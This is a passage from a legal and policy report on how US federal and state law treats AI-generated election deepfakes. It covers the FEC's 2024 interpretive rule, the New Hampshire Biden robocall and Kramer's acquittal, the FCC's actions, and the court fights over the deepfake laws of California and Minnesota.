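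The institute's concern about parody was better founded. The FEC once considered two political committees whose names spelled out "ASS PAC" and "TROLL". Two commissioners accepted that the committees were satire. The commission first split 3–3 on a staff recommendation to pursue the matter, then dismissed it 4–2. Cases involving a chatbot that improvises in a politician's voice would be harder to decide.

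Cooksey also took several bills in Congress that would give the FEC explicit power over deceptive AI content as a sign that it did not already have that power. This is only moderate evidence, because legislators also propose bills to settle disputed points, and 52 of them had told the FEC that it could act under existing law. He also thought a court would probably strike down the rule under the First Amendment because less restrictive measures were available, and he cited a Supreme Court decision that lists disclosure as one of them. But the July petition exempted deepfakes that disclosed the use of AI, so the proposed rule was closer to a disclosure requirement than his argument implies.

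The statute's text better supports the objectors when an ad names its sponsor. Someone who sees a fake video of Trump above the words "Paid for by" his rival's campaign may be badly misled about what Trump said, but not about who is addressing them. Public Citizen's reading is more plausible for an anonymous recording, where the cloned voice is the only clue to the source. Even then, listeners may take the recording for a leak rather than a message from the candidate. In that case, its maker has not claimed to speak on the candidate's behalf.

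### The votes of September 2024

The FEC's agenda for its *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) listed two proposals for disposing of the petition. The three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, had put forward the first in August. On 10 September, Dickerson and Trainor joined two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, in offering a compromise. The FEC would refuse to make a rule and at the same time issue guidance, which Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues had drafted in *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124* (2024).

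The FEC approved both parts of the compromise on 19 September. Its announcement (FEC, 2024) gives no vote counts, but Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reports that the guidance passed 5–1, with the Democrat Ellen Weintraub opposed. Torchinsky and Roberts, whose law firm had argued against the petition, give the same count for the refusal in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024).

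They also describe an earlier vote of 3 to 1, with two abstentions, as the decision not to make a rule. That vote can't have decided the matter, because the FEC needs four votes to act. The numbers would fit a vote on the first proposal, with the three Republicans in favor, Weintraub against and the other two Democrats abstaining.

The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) is an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law without adding to it. It describes section 30124 as "technology neutral", meaning that a person can commit fraudulent misrepresentation with AI, a forged signature, an altered document "or any other means". The rule does not bind the public or the FEC.

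This settled a point that had hardly been in dispute, since even Cooksey agreed that section 30124 already covered AI-made messages that fit its terms. The two sides disagreed about whether making an opponent appear to speak fits those terms. The FEC left that question for individual cases, so in October 2024 a campaign lawyer still could not tell from the guidance whether a fake video of an opponent was illegal.

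When the draft appeared, Weissman had complained in Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the FEC was preparing to "punt". Common Dreams noted that Weintraub supported the petition while Lindenbaum and Broussard did not. The refusal was therefore not simply a Republican veto. In her own statement, Weintraub acknowledged the limits of the statute but argued that the FEC could still have set criteria for recognizing misrepresentation and explained the effect of a disclaimer. She said it could have done so before the election if it had moved faster.

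### What the commissioners expected others to do

*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024) called the guidance "a small piece of the puzzle" and said traditional regulators were "not likely to stop all of the threats" from AI. A campaign attacking its opponent will probably comply with a labeling rule, but a foreign government or another "rogue actor" probably won't. The commissioners wanted intelligence agencies to expose such actors, citizens to get better at judging information, and Congress to pass broader laws. They did not mention the companies whose models are used to make the fakes.

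Cooksey counted the companies' voluntary measures, such as watermarks and AI detectors, among the practical reasons for the FEC to stay out. He also thought AI would be good for campaigns because it could help them reach voters more personally and target very specific groups. OpenAI, the strictest of the companies, prohibits campaigns from using its models for much of this. Cooksey was therefore relying partly on companies to prevent harm when one of them was also blocking uses he considered beneficial.

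Cooksey made a stronger point when he argued that doctored images are nothing new. He gave the example of a picture that Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff made from two photographs and circulated shortly before the 1950 midterms. It appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognized the fake, but Tydings lost his seat anyway, so the example also suggests that exposing a fake may not undo its effect.

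### The statute applied to four avatars

| Avatar | Impersonation ban | Fundraising ban |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's own bot | Does not apply, because the candidate is speaking for himself | Does not apply if the candidate authorized the request for money |
| Dean.Bot | Does not apply to a super PAC | Would apply only if the bot asked for money while fraudulently claiming to act for Phillips |
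| A rival campaign's deepfake | Applies if the campaign passes the message off as the other candidate's own; otherwise doubtful | Applies if the fake fraudulently asks for money on the other candidate's behalf |
| An outside group's deepfake | Does not apply, however deceptive the fake is | Applies if the fake fraudulently asks for money on the candidate's behalf |

A candidate's own bot does not misrepresent its authority to speak for the candidate. It would remain lawful under section 30124 even if it gave voters the wrong polling date, because the section does not cover accuracy.

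We Deserve Better, the super PAC behind Dean.Bot, was not a candidate, and no one has shown that it was an agent of one. Visitors had to click past a disclaimer before the bot spoke, which makes fraud hard to argue. OpenAI suspended the developer partly because Phillips had not consented. Under section 30124, his lack of consent would have mattered only if the bot had been raising money in his name.

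The impersonation ban did apply to Bentley Hensel, the congressional candidate in Virginia who built DonBot to answer as his opponent, Don Beyer. It is less clear whether he violated it, because he announced that DonBot was an AI he had made, so it would be hard to accuse him of passing it off as Beyer's. If he had put an unlabeled Beyer bot on a website designed to look like Beyer's and used it to discourage Beyer's supporters from voting, his conduct would have been much more like the letter that Tuchman's campaign sent on Democratic letterhead.

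The largest gap in the law is for deepfakes made by outside groups. A super PAC can spend millions of dollars on a fake video of a candidate without violating section 30124, provided it does not use the video to raise money fraudulently. If the candidate's opponent released the same video, one could at least argue that the opponent had broken the law.

Ordinary disclaimer rules do apply to outside groups. A campaign's ad must say that the campaign paid for it. An ad that an outside group paid for and no candidate approved must name the group, give its address, phone number or website, and say that no candidate authorized it. In television and radio ads, candidates must also say in their own voice that they approve the message. The rules cover most paid advertising by political committees and their public websites.

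The Congressional Research Service notes that these rules do not require an ad to disclose its use of AI-generated content. They can also protect the maker of a deepfake. Lee Goodman, a former commissioner, wrote in 2018 that a proper disclaimer creates "a strong presumption against finding misrepresentation". A campaign that names itself clearly is therefore fairly safe under section 30124, although viewers cannot tell from "Paid for by" whether the candidate on the screen really said those words.

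### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC promised to decide AI cases one at a time, but it is not known to have decided any. When Cooksey wrote in September 2024, the commissioners had not considered any enforcement matter or request for advice involving AI. On 1 May 2025, the FEC lost the four-member quorum it needs to make such decisions, after two Republican commissioners left and President Trump dismissed Weintraub. Trainor resigned a few months later to run for Congress, leaving only Broussard and Lindenbaum.

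Broussard (2026) explained in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that the FEC's lawyers were still accepting complaints and making recommendations about them. The commissioners could not act on those recommendations, issue advisory opinions or make rules. In 2026, the agency could therefore have received and analyzed a candidate's complaint about a deepfake, but not decided it.

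The public can't tell how many such complaints there are, because the law keeps FEC investigations confidential while they are open. The total backlog had passed 300 cases by December 2026, and nearly a third of them were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Suing the FEC over its delays did not help much. When Senate Majority PAC, a super PAC, did so, the agency responded with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (FEC, 2026).

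The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases under campaign finance law (Garrett 2025). Prosecutors would generally have to show a knowing and willful violation, so prosecution is a last resort for blatant fraud and doesn't replace a regulator that can answer a campaign's questions in advance.

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but the Senate Rules Committee did not advance them until 1 December, four weeks after the midterms. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December on a list of more than 100 nominees that included both.

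Their arrival would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party. Every decision that requires four votes would then have to be unanimous. The 2024 compromise shows that the commission's Republicans and Democrats can agree on AI, but they agreed by leaving the hardest question open. They would have to answer that question to punish anyone for a deepfake of an opponent.

### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

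Congress could fill most of these gaps by passing the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The 2023 version, S. 2770, would have prohibited anyone, including super PACs, from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media of a federal candidate in order to influence an election or raise money. It would also have let candidates sue for damages or a court order without waiting for the FEC. The Senate Rules Committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate did not pass it.

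Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reintroduced the bill as S. 1213 in March 2025, again with Republican support. It went back to the Rules Committee and has had no known vote since. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would treat the four avatars differently than section 30124 does. A deceptive video would be illegal whether a rival campaign or an outside group made it. A candidate's own honest bot would remain legal, and Dean.Bot probably would too, because of its disclaimer.

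### The call in Biden's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters in the state got a call from what sounded like Joe Biden. The voice used one of his favorite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting then. The caller ID showed a number connected to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to organize a write-in campaign for Biden.

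Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. He paid Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, $150 to make the recording, and Carpenter used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. Kramer later said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

Kramer had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, to help get Phillips on the ballot in other states. If Kramer had made the calls as an agent of Phillips's campaign, section 30124's ban on impersonation would have applied to him. The campaign said it had known nothing about the calls, and Kramer said he had acted on his own. If that is true, section 30124 did not cover him, because he was not acting for a campaign and had not asked anyone for money.

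Ten days after the robocalls went out, the Institute for Free Speech asked in a letter to the FEC how the agency could possibly decide whether the message had damaged Biden. The Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the New Hampshire primary, and Biden had neither campaigned there nor put his name on the ballot, so he arguably didn't want people to vote in it. The FEC's own definition of "damaging" partly answers this question. Biden's supporters were asking people to write in his name, and a call telling Democrats to stay home would tend to reduce his vote. Still, the FEC would have had to prove that Kramer intended this.

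### ElevenLabs and the FCC respond

ElevenLabs acted first. Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, analyzed the recording and concluded that it had probably been made with ElevenLabs' software. By Friday 26 January, five days after the calls, Bloomberg was reporting that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the person who made it. The suspension came three days after the primary. Carpenter lost his account, but Kramer, who had only paid for the work, was unaffected. ElevenLabs then began developing a block on cloning the voices of leading candidates, which is more useful because it can stop a recording before anyone hears it.

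On 8 February, the FCC responded by announcing a unanimous ruling that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's consent requirement for artificial voices also covers voices generated by AI. People who receive an illegal call can sue for at least $500, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents.

The FCC had needed 18 days, while the FEC took 14 months to answer Public Citizen's July petition. The comparison is a little unfair to the FEC, because the FCC had a statute whose wording plainly covered the new technology. Under the FCC's ruling, a campaign can still generally make up to three artificial-voice calls to a landline in 30 days without the recipient's consent. The ruling also does not require consent from the candidate whose voice is cloned.

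The penalties were for caller ID violations and had less to do with AI than the publicity suggested. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing, which means sending false caller ID information to deceive or cause harm. If he had let his own number appear, the FCC would have needed another ground, such as the lack of consent to an artificial voice. It is not clear whether he has paid. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the network, had agreed in August to pay $1 million because it had vouched for caller ID information without checking it properly. Lingo also promised stricter checks on its customers. Those checks may do more than the fine to prevent another such call, since a caller who can afford $150 for a recording still needs a phone company to carry it.

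The FCC also tried to extend its regulation of AI from telephone calls to political ads. In July 2024 it proposed requiring broadcasters to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content and to note this in their public files. The proposal covered both truthful and deceptive uses of AI, but not ads that appeared only online.

Cooksey, the FEC's chairman, had already objected in June, when the plan was still a draft. He wrote to the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, that it would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction and could confuse people before the election. Three days later Weintraub, another FEC commissioner, wrote to Rosenworcel that the FCC had expertise to contribute. The FEC decided three months later not to make a rule of its own. The FCC is not known to have adopted the proposal. Brendan Carr, who voted against it as a commissioner, has chaired the agency since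 January 2025.

### The acquittal in New Hampshire

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under two state laws that predated the technology. He went to trial in June 2025 on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. He did not deny organizing the calls.

Kramer's defense rested partly on facts the Institute for Free Speech had pointed out to the FEC 17 months earlier. He argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction it, so there was no real vote to suppress. On the impersonation charges, he argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. The jury acquitted him of all 22 charges.

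Juries do not give reasons, so we can't tell which of these arguments succeeded, or whether jurors just believed that he meant the calls as a warning. The verdict is weak evidence that the state's laws can't deal with cloned voices, because most elections have declared candidates and are fully recognized by both parties. A defendant who cloned a candidate's voice in such an election could not use the arguments about the primary's status or Biden's absence from the ballot.

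## State deepfake laws and the court challenges in California and Minnesota

State legislatures have written most of the American law on election deepfakes. By June 2026, 31 states had enacted such laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight have disclosure laws, which allow labeled deepfakes, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas have prohibition laws, which ban certain deepfakes even when labeled. California and Texas acted first, in 2019, and most of the others followed in 2024 or later.

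By that June, courts had struck down two of these states' laws, California's and Hawaii's, under the First Amendment, as Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*. All three prohibition laws were still in force, so the conference must count the two that were struck down as disclosure laws. California's law banned more than that classification suggests, and the challenges to Minnesota's ban have so far failed on procedural grounds. This helps explain why courts had struck down only disclosure laws, even though a ban restricts speech more than a label does.

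### The parts of a typical statute

Disclosure laws usually ban deepfakes unless they carry a label. California's 2019 law forbids distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate with actual malice and with intent to injure the candidate's reputation or sway voters by deceit, "unless the media includes a disclosure that it has been manipulated". The quotation is from the summary of the law in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026).

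A prohibition law does not exempt labeled deepfakes. In Texas it is a crime to create a deepfake video and have it distributed within 30 days of an election "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result". The video must also be made with intent to deceive, so a prominent label might still help a defendant by suggesting that he did not mean to deceive anyone.

Most of these statutes cover only "materially deceptive" media. A bill that California enacted in September 2026 defines this as audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or altered digitally so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" (GovBuddy, *AB 502*, 2026). An obvious cartoon or a photograph with adjusted brightness does not meet that definition.

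| Law | When it applies | Required state of mind | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 502 (2026) | 30 days before an election; for fakes of election officials or voting equipment, also 38 days after | Knowing the content is false, or reckless disregard for the truth | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the race, election officials | Court order, damages, legal fees |
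| Texas (2019) | 30 days before an election | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota (2023) | 90 days before an election, as first enacted | Knowledge or reckless disregard that it is a deepfake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors; a court can also order a halt to publication | Up to 90 days and $1,000; up to five years and $10,000 for a repeat within five years |
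| Maryland (2026) | All year | Knowing or reckless conduct, with an aim such as influencing a vote | Prosecutors | Up to five years and $5,000 |

The Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024) is the source for the Minnesota penalties. Maryland's law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but does not define that harm. As the Kansas Press Association's article points out, misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically violate the law.

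Many of the laws make exceptions for satire and news. AB 502 exempts content that a reasonable person would recognize as satire or parody. It also exempts newspapers and broadcasters that show fake content and make clear that it is fake, and stations that federal law requires to carry a candidate's ad uncensored.

State deepfake laws differ in whom they cover. Utah's disclosure law applies to parties, political committees and others who spend campaign contributions, while Oregon's is not limited to particular groups (Wyoming Legislature, 2024). A satirist with no campaign money would be outside Utah's law but might have to comply with Oregon's. Louisiana's 2026 law on campaign ads excludes federal candidates, so a fake video of someone running for Congress needs no label under that law. Leaving the label off a fake of a state candidate can bring up to two years in prison if the fake damages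 the candidate's reputation or deceives voters.

### Whether the laws reach a live chatbot

Legislators wrote most of these laws with recordings in mind. AB 502 covers "audio or visual media", so it probably does not apply to a chatbot that imitates a candidate only in text. One of the legislature's findings mentions deceptive "text content", but the act's definition leaves it out. The act otherwise refers to text messages only as a means of delivery, so a campaign could violate it by texting voters a fake video of an opponent, but not by texting them invented sentences in the opponent's name.

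Voice bots are a harder case. A cloned voice is audio, but a bot answering a voter's question is not playing a recording. The voter believes the candidate is speaking now, and a court would have to decide whether a live reply can pass for an "authentic record". Minnesota's definition may leave more room, since FindLaw describes it as extending to a "technological representation" of speech. A law Louisiana passed in May 2026 fits voice bots best. It covers campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice, and it requires the caller to disclose this at the beginning. Voters need that disclosure whether the voice is live or recorded. Violators face civil fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for later ones.

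The required state of mind is another obstacle, because a chatbot's owner does not know in advance what it will say. DonBot got Don Beyer's presidential endorsement wrong, although its maker wanted it to be accurate. A plaintiff would have to show that releasing a program known to make such mistakes was reckless.

Minnesota and California treat authorized avatars differently. Minnesota's law applies only if the person depicted did not consent, so a candidate there may use an avatar of himself freely. California's AB 502 appears to require a label even when the candidate consents. It exempts candidates who portray themselves saying things they never said, but only if the media carries a disclosure, which in a video must stay on screen throughout. California's separate law on undisclosed bots fits a text-only chatbot more closely.

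### Whether they bind the company that made the model

These laws mainly apply to the person who distributes a deepfake. Texas's law applies only if the same person creates the video and causes its distribution. Maryland's law covers creating a deepfake as well as using or spreading one, but a company whose model produces a video for a customer will rarely share the customer's intent to influence an election. None of the laws in the table requires a model provider to refuse a request or watermark its output.

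California has gone further and exempted many of these companies. AB 502 imposes no liability on an "interactive computer service", a term it borrows from Section 230, the 1996 liability shield for online services. The term covers services that let many people use a computer server, which includes social networks and arguably OpenAI and Google. Section 230 protects such a service only for information that someone else provided, and it is doubtful whether a video generated by the company's own model qualifies. The exemption in AB 502 has no such condition, so an AI company could be immune under the California law even if Section 230 did not protect it.

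States can write laws that bind companies that make AI tools. On 7 May 2026 Minnesota enacted a ban on AI tools that create nude images of real people, with 197 legislators in favor and one against. The law lets officials fine companies that enable the creation of such images, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. A federal judge refused to block it, reasoning in part that a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

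A similar law on candidate avatars would be harder to defend because it would restrict political speech. Lawyers advising AI companies currently have little election law to apply. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka warns campaigns, their vendors and AI developers about the risks of outdated rules written for other problems.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

The lawsuit over California's two 2024 deepfake laws arose from a video mocking Kamala Harris. On 26 July that year Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released the video, in which an AI clone of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", and labeled it as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and said such manipulation should be illegal. On 17 September he signed AB 2655, which regulated large online platforms, and AB 2839, which regulated people who distribute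 deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the lawyer and commentator Kelly Chang Rickert, X Corp. and the video platform Rumble later joined the litigation.

AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, and to label some other deceptive content. The practical case for such a law is strong because a platform can make a fake unavailable to millions of viewers within minutes, while a candidate who sues an anonymous uploader may not even learn the uploader's name before the election. The law also limited the remedy to court orders, so a platform that misjudged a post would not have risked paying damages under it.

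But Section 230 forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Deciding whether to keep or remove a post is a publisher's job, and AB 2655 would have let people sue a platform for doing it badly. The bill limited the remedy to court orders, but Section 230 bars the lawsuit whatever the plaintiff asks for.

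On 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 preempted AB 2655. *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (Daily Journal, 2025) reports that he could not save any part of it because "the entire statute is preempted". Later that month he made the ruling permanent in the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The order rests on Section 230 alone, so it does not decide whether a takedown duty also violates the First Amendment.

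California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. In their answer of 11 March, the challengers defended the Section 230 ruling and argued that AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment by interfering with platforms' decisions about political content. There is no known decision yet.

### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

AB 2839 prohibited distributing materially deceptive media of a candidate if it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The ban applied for the 120 days before an election, and for fakes about election officials and voting equipment it continued for 60 days afterward. Anyone who received such media could sue for damages. Satirists and candidates who made fakes of themselves were exempt if they labeled the media, but a label did not exempt a serious fake of an opponent.

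The state argued that the law covered only media presented as a record of real events and left room for parody. It compared these fakes to defamation and fraud, falsehoods that the First Amendment has long allowed governments to punish. It said that a fake meant to manipulate voters causes a harm the law can recognize. The legislature also argued, in AB 502's findings, that voters start to pay attention in the last few weeks before an election, so a convincing fake can influence them before anyone has time to correct it.

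The challengers answered that California was making itself the judge of political truth, and they likened AB 2839 to the Sedition Act of 1798, under which the Adams administration prosecuted its critics. They could also rely on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors and held that falsity alone does not remove a statement from the First Amendment's protection. Kohls's lawyers also said that the label the law required, which had to be as large as the largest other text in a video, would not fit on his.

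Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He began by applying strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Courts apply the test when a law singles out speech because of its content, as AB 2839 did by targeting media about candidates and elections. The law also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination, and it gave candidates and broadcasters more lenient rules than satirists.

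The judge rejected the comparison with defamation because the law punished content that was merely likely to do harm, and because damage to "electoral prospects" is much vaguer than damage to a reputation. He rejected the comparison with fraud because fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but held that the state had not chosen the least restrictive way to do it, since fact-checkers and opponents could answer a fake with more speech. He also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

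Mendez said that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (The Washington Times, 2025). His reasoning is weakest for a fake that appears the night before the vote, when there is no time to answer it. California could have made this objection more strongly if its ban had not started four months before the election. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, calls the decision a landmark, though a ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts.

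### A ban, a label and a duty to remove posts

The takedown duty failed because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms, so Mendez did not need to weigh California's interest in fair elections against freedom of speech. Congress could remove that obstacle by amending Section 230, but the First Amendment would still apply to the ban, AB 2839. Maryland has avoided the Section 230 problem by letting its chief election administrator ask a court to order the removal of misinformation about voting, but not from an online service that merely hosts it.

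Courts have generally been more receptive to disclosure requirements than to bans, according to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026). This is because a speaker who must add a label can still deliver the message. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld requirements that political ads name their sponsor. It applied exacting scrutiny, a milder test that requires only a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important public interest.

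Mendez nevertheless rejected AB 2839's labels for satire, which he said would "kill the joke". Unlike a notice of who paid for an ad, which adds a fact about its source, a notice that a parody is fake can spoil the parody. A smaller label on paid campaign ads would be easier to defend, partly because campaigns already have to carry disclaimers.

Research by the American Association of Political Consultants found that a disclaimer changes how at least some voters interpret an ad. Adam Silver, who chairs the state commission that enforces California's separate AI disclaimer for political ads, was referring to this research when he said in Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026) that the disclaimer is becoming "an intermediary" between the campaign and the voter.

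The Kansas Press Association's article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warning labels made people less likely to believe misleading AI images. But labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to reduce people's willingness to share it. The article also describes a study which found that people trusted even accurate headlines less if they carried an AI label. States can cite the first result as evidence that labels work, and challengers can cite the last as evidence that labels burden honest speakers.

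A court struck down Hawaii's disclosure law in January 2026, so requiring disclosure does not guarantee that a law will survive a challenge. Powers Gardner and Cleland recommend laws that target concrete harms, such as lies about when and where to vote, impersonation of candidates and fabricated endorsements. They would also require intent to deceive, limit the rules to the days just before voting and apply them to campaigns and paid consultants rather than to everyone who shares a clip. Texas's deepfake law meets several of these conditions and has survived, but it has not faced a challenge like the one in California. A Texas court struck down a broader provision of the same statute.

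### What California did in 2026

The legislature responded to the ruling by rewriting AB 2839 as AB 502, which passed its final Assembly vote 61 to 17 on 30 August. Newsom signed it on 19 September, and it took effect immediately, in time for the midterms.

AB 502 corrects most of the specific faults that Mendez identified. It shortens the period covered before an election from 120 days to 30. It applies to fakes that would be "material to a voter's electoral decisions", whether they help or hurt the candidate, and this should answer the objection about viewpoint. Recognizable parody no longer needs a label. People who merely saw a fake can no longer sue, and those who can must prove their case by clear and convincing evidence.

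AB 502 leaves other objections unanswered. It still singles out speech about elections, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny again, and it still treats candidates who make deepfakes of themselves more leniently than other people. A serious deepfake of an opponent is still illegal even if it carries an ordinary AI label, so California would have to persuade a judge that a label is not enough in the final month. That is more plausible for 30 days than for 120, although the label experiments would give it little support. No court is known to have ruled on the law yet.

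Newsom also signed AB 686, which extends California's 2019 disclosure law to 2031. The law had been due to expire on 1 January 2027.

### The two cases in Minnesota

Kohls sued Minnesota ten days after he sued California, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. People who violate Minnesota's law can face jail as well as lawsuits, and Kohls's lawyers describe the law as a ban on AI-generated parody of politicians. The state could point out that the law applies only to fakes made without consent and with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence an election.

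The courts did not rule on these arguments. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law, and on 9 February 2026 the region's federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, agreed with her. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. Provinzino had found that Kohls lacked standing, the right to sue, because nobody would mistake his labeled parodies for real recordings. He had won in California partly because the state could not say whether his video was legal.

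X Corp. filed its own suit in 2025, arguing that Minnesota's law was vague, too broad and a prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication), and that it interfered with the company's right to decide what to publish (AI for Lawyers, *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*). X also invoked Section 230. Provinzino paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let X pursue the Section 230 claim (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025).

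In December 2025 she ruled that X lacked standing on that claim too. The law punishes people who spread a deepfake in order to influence an election, and X had shown no sign of doing so. She wrote that the company was "agnostic about a user's motivation", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X had presented itself as a largely passive host, which helps a company claim immunity under Section 230 but made it hard for X to show that the Minnesota law threatened it. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* lists no later ruling.

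Minnesota can therefore enforce its ban, but no court has held that the ban is constitutional, and another plaintiff could still get it struck down. A campaign consultant who had made a realistic deepfake of an opponent and sued promptly would have a much stronger claim to standing than Kohls or X.

### The federal push against state AI laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI models for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). The clause did not single out election deepfakes, and its effect on state deepfake laws would have depended on how each law was written. California could have defended AB 2839, which covered any digitally altered media, as a rule about deception, and Texas could have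 done the same for its law, which does not mention AI. Louisiana's rule on campaign calls would have been more likely to be blocked, because it applies only to voices reproduced with AI.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and private plaintiffs brought the California and Minnesota cases. So far, Section 230, which predates deepfakes by two decades, has weakened state rules on election deepfakes more than any other federal law.

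Congress has not replaced the state rules with a federal one. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed requiring a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated audio and video of candidates. The requirement would give campaigns one national standard, but it would override stricter state laws only if Congress made that clear.

### How often states have enforced these laws

There is no known conviction or damages award under a state election deepfake law. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) observe in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* that the lack of litigation leaves no precedent on which uses of AI the laws cover. In the best-known lawsuits, satirists and platforms are trying to overturn the laws.

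Laws can deter people without any prosecutions, so Gueorguieva and colleagues also looked for an effect on what campaigns publish. They collected websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025 and ran software that detects AI-generated text and images. Overall, candidates in states with a deepfake law did not produce measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere. They produced modestly less in federal races, but not in state and municipal ones. Campaigns often did not disclose their use of AI.

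This is only weak evidence that the laws fail to deter deception. The software counted all the AI content it could detect, including routine policy pages, while the laws mostly prohibit deceptive fakes. A law could have stopped every fake confession in a state without visibly changing the total. The same problem affects a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which found 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026. About 7 in 10 carried no disclosure, but many may not have needed one.

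The lack of cases has several likely causes. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that state election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor new technology in campaigns. Prosecutors must prove what a defendant knew and intended, which can take months, but a fake usually does its harm within days. Many of the laws are so new that 2026 was their first general election. A lawsuit may draw more attention to the fake, and a candidate who has won the election has little reason to sue.

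## Fake opponents in 2026 campaign ads and tests of the tools that make them

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also made avatars of their opponents, usually in short videos that showed the opponent saying things they had never said. Candidates who objected sent legal letters and filed complaints, but none is known to have won a court order or a penalty. There is also no public sign that an AI company acted against the maker of such a video. In most cases, nobody outside the campaign knows which company's model it used.

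### Jon Ossoff and Rebecca Cooke

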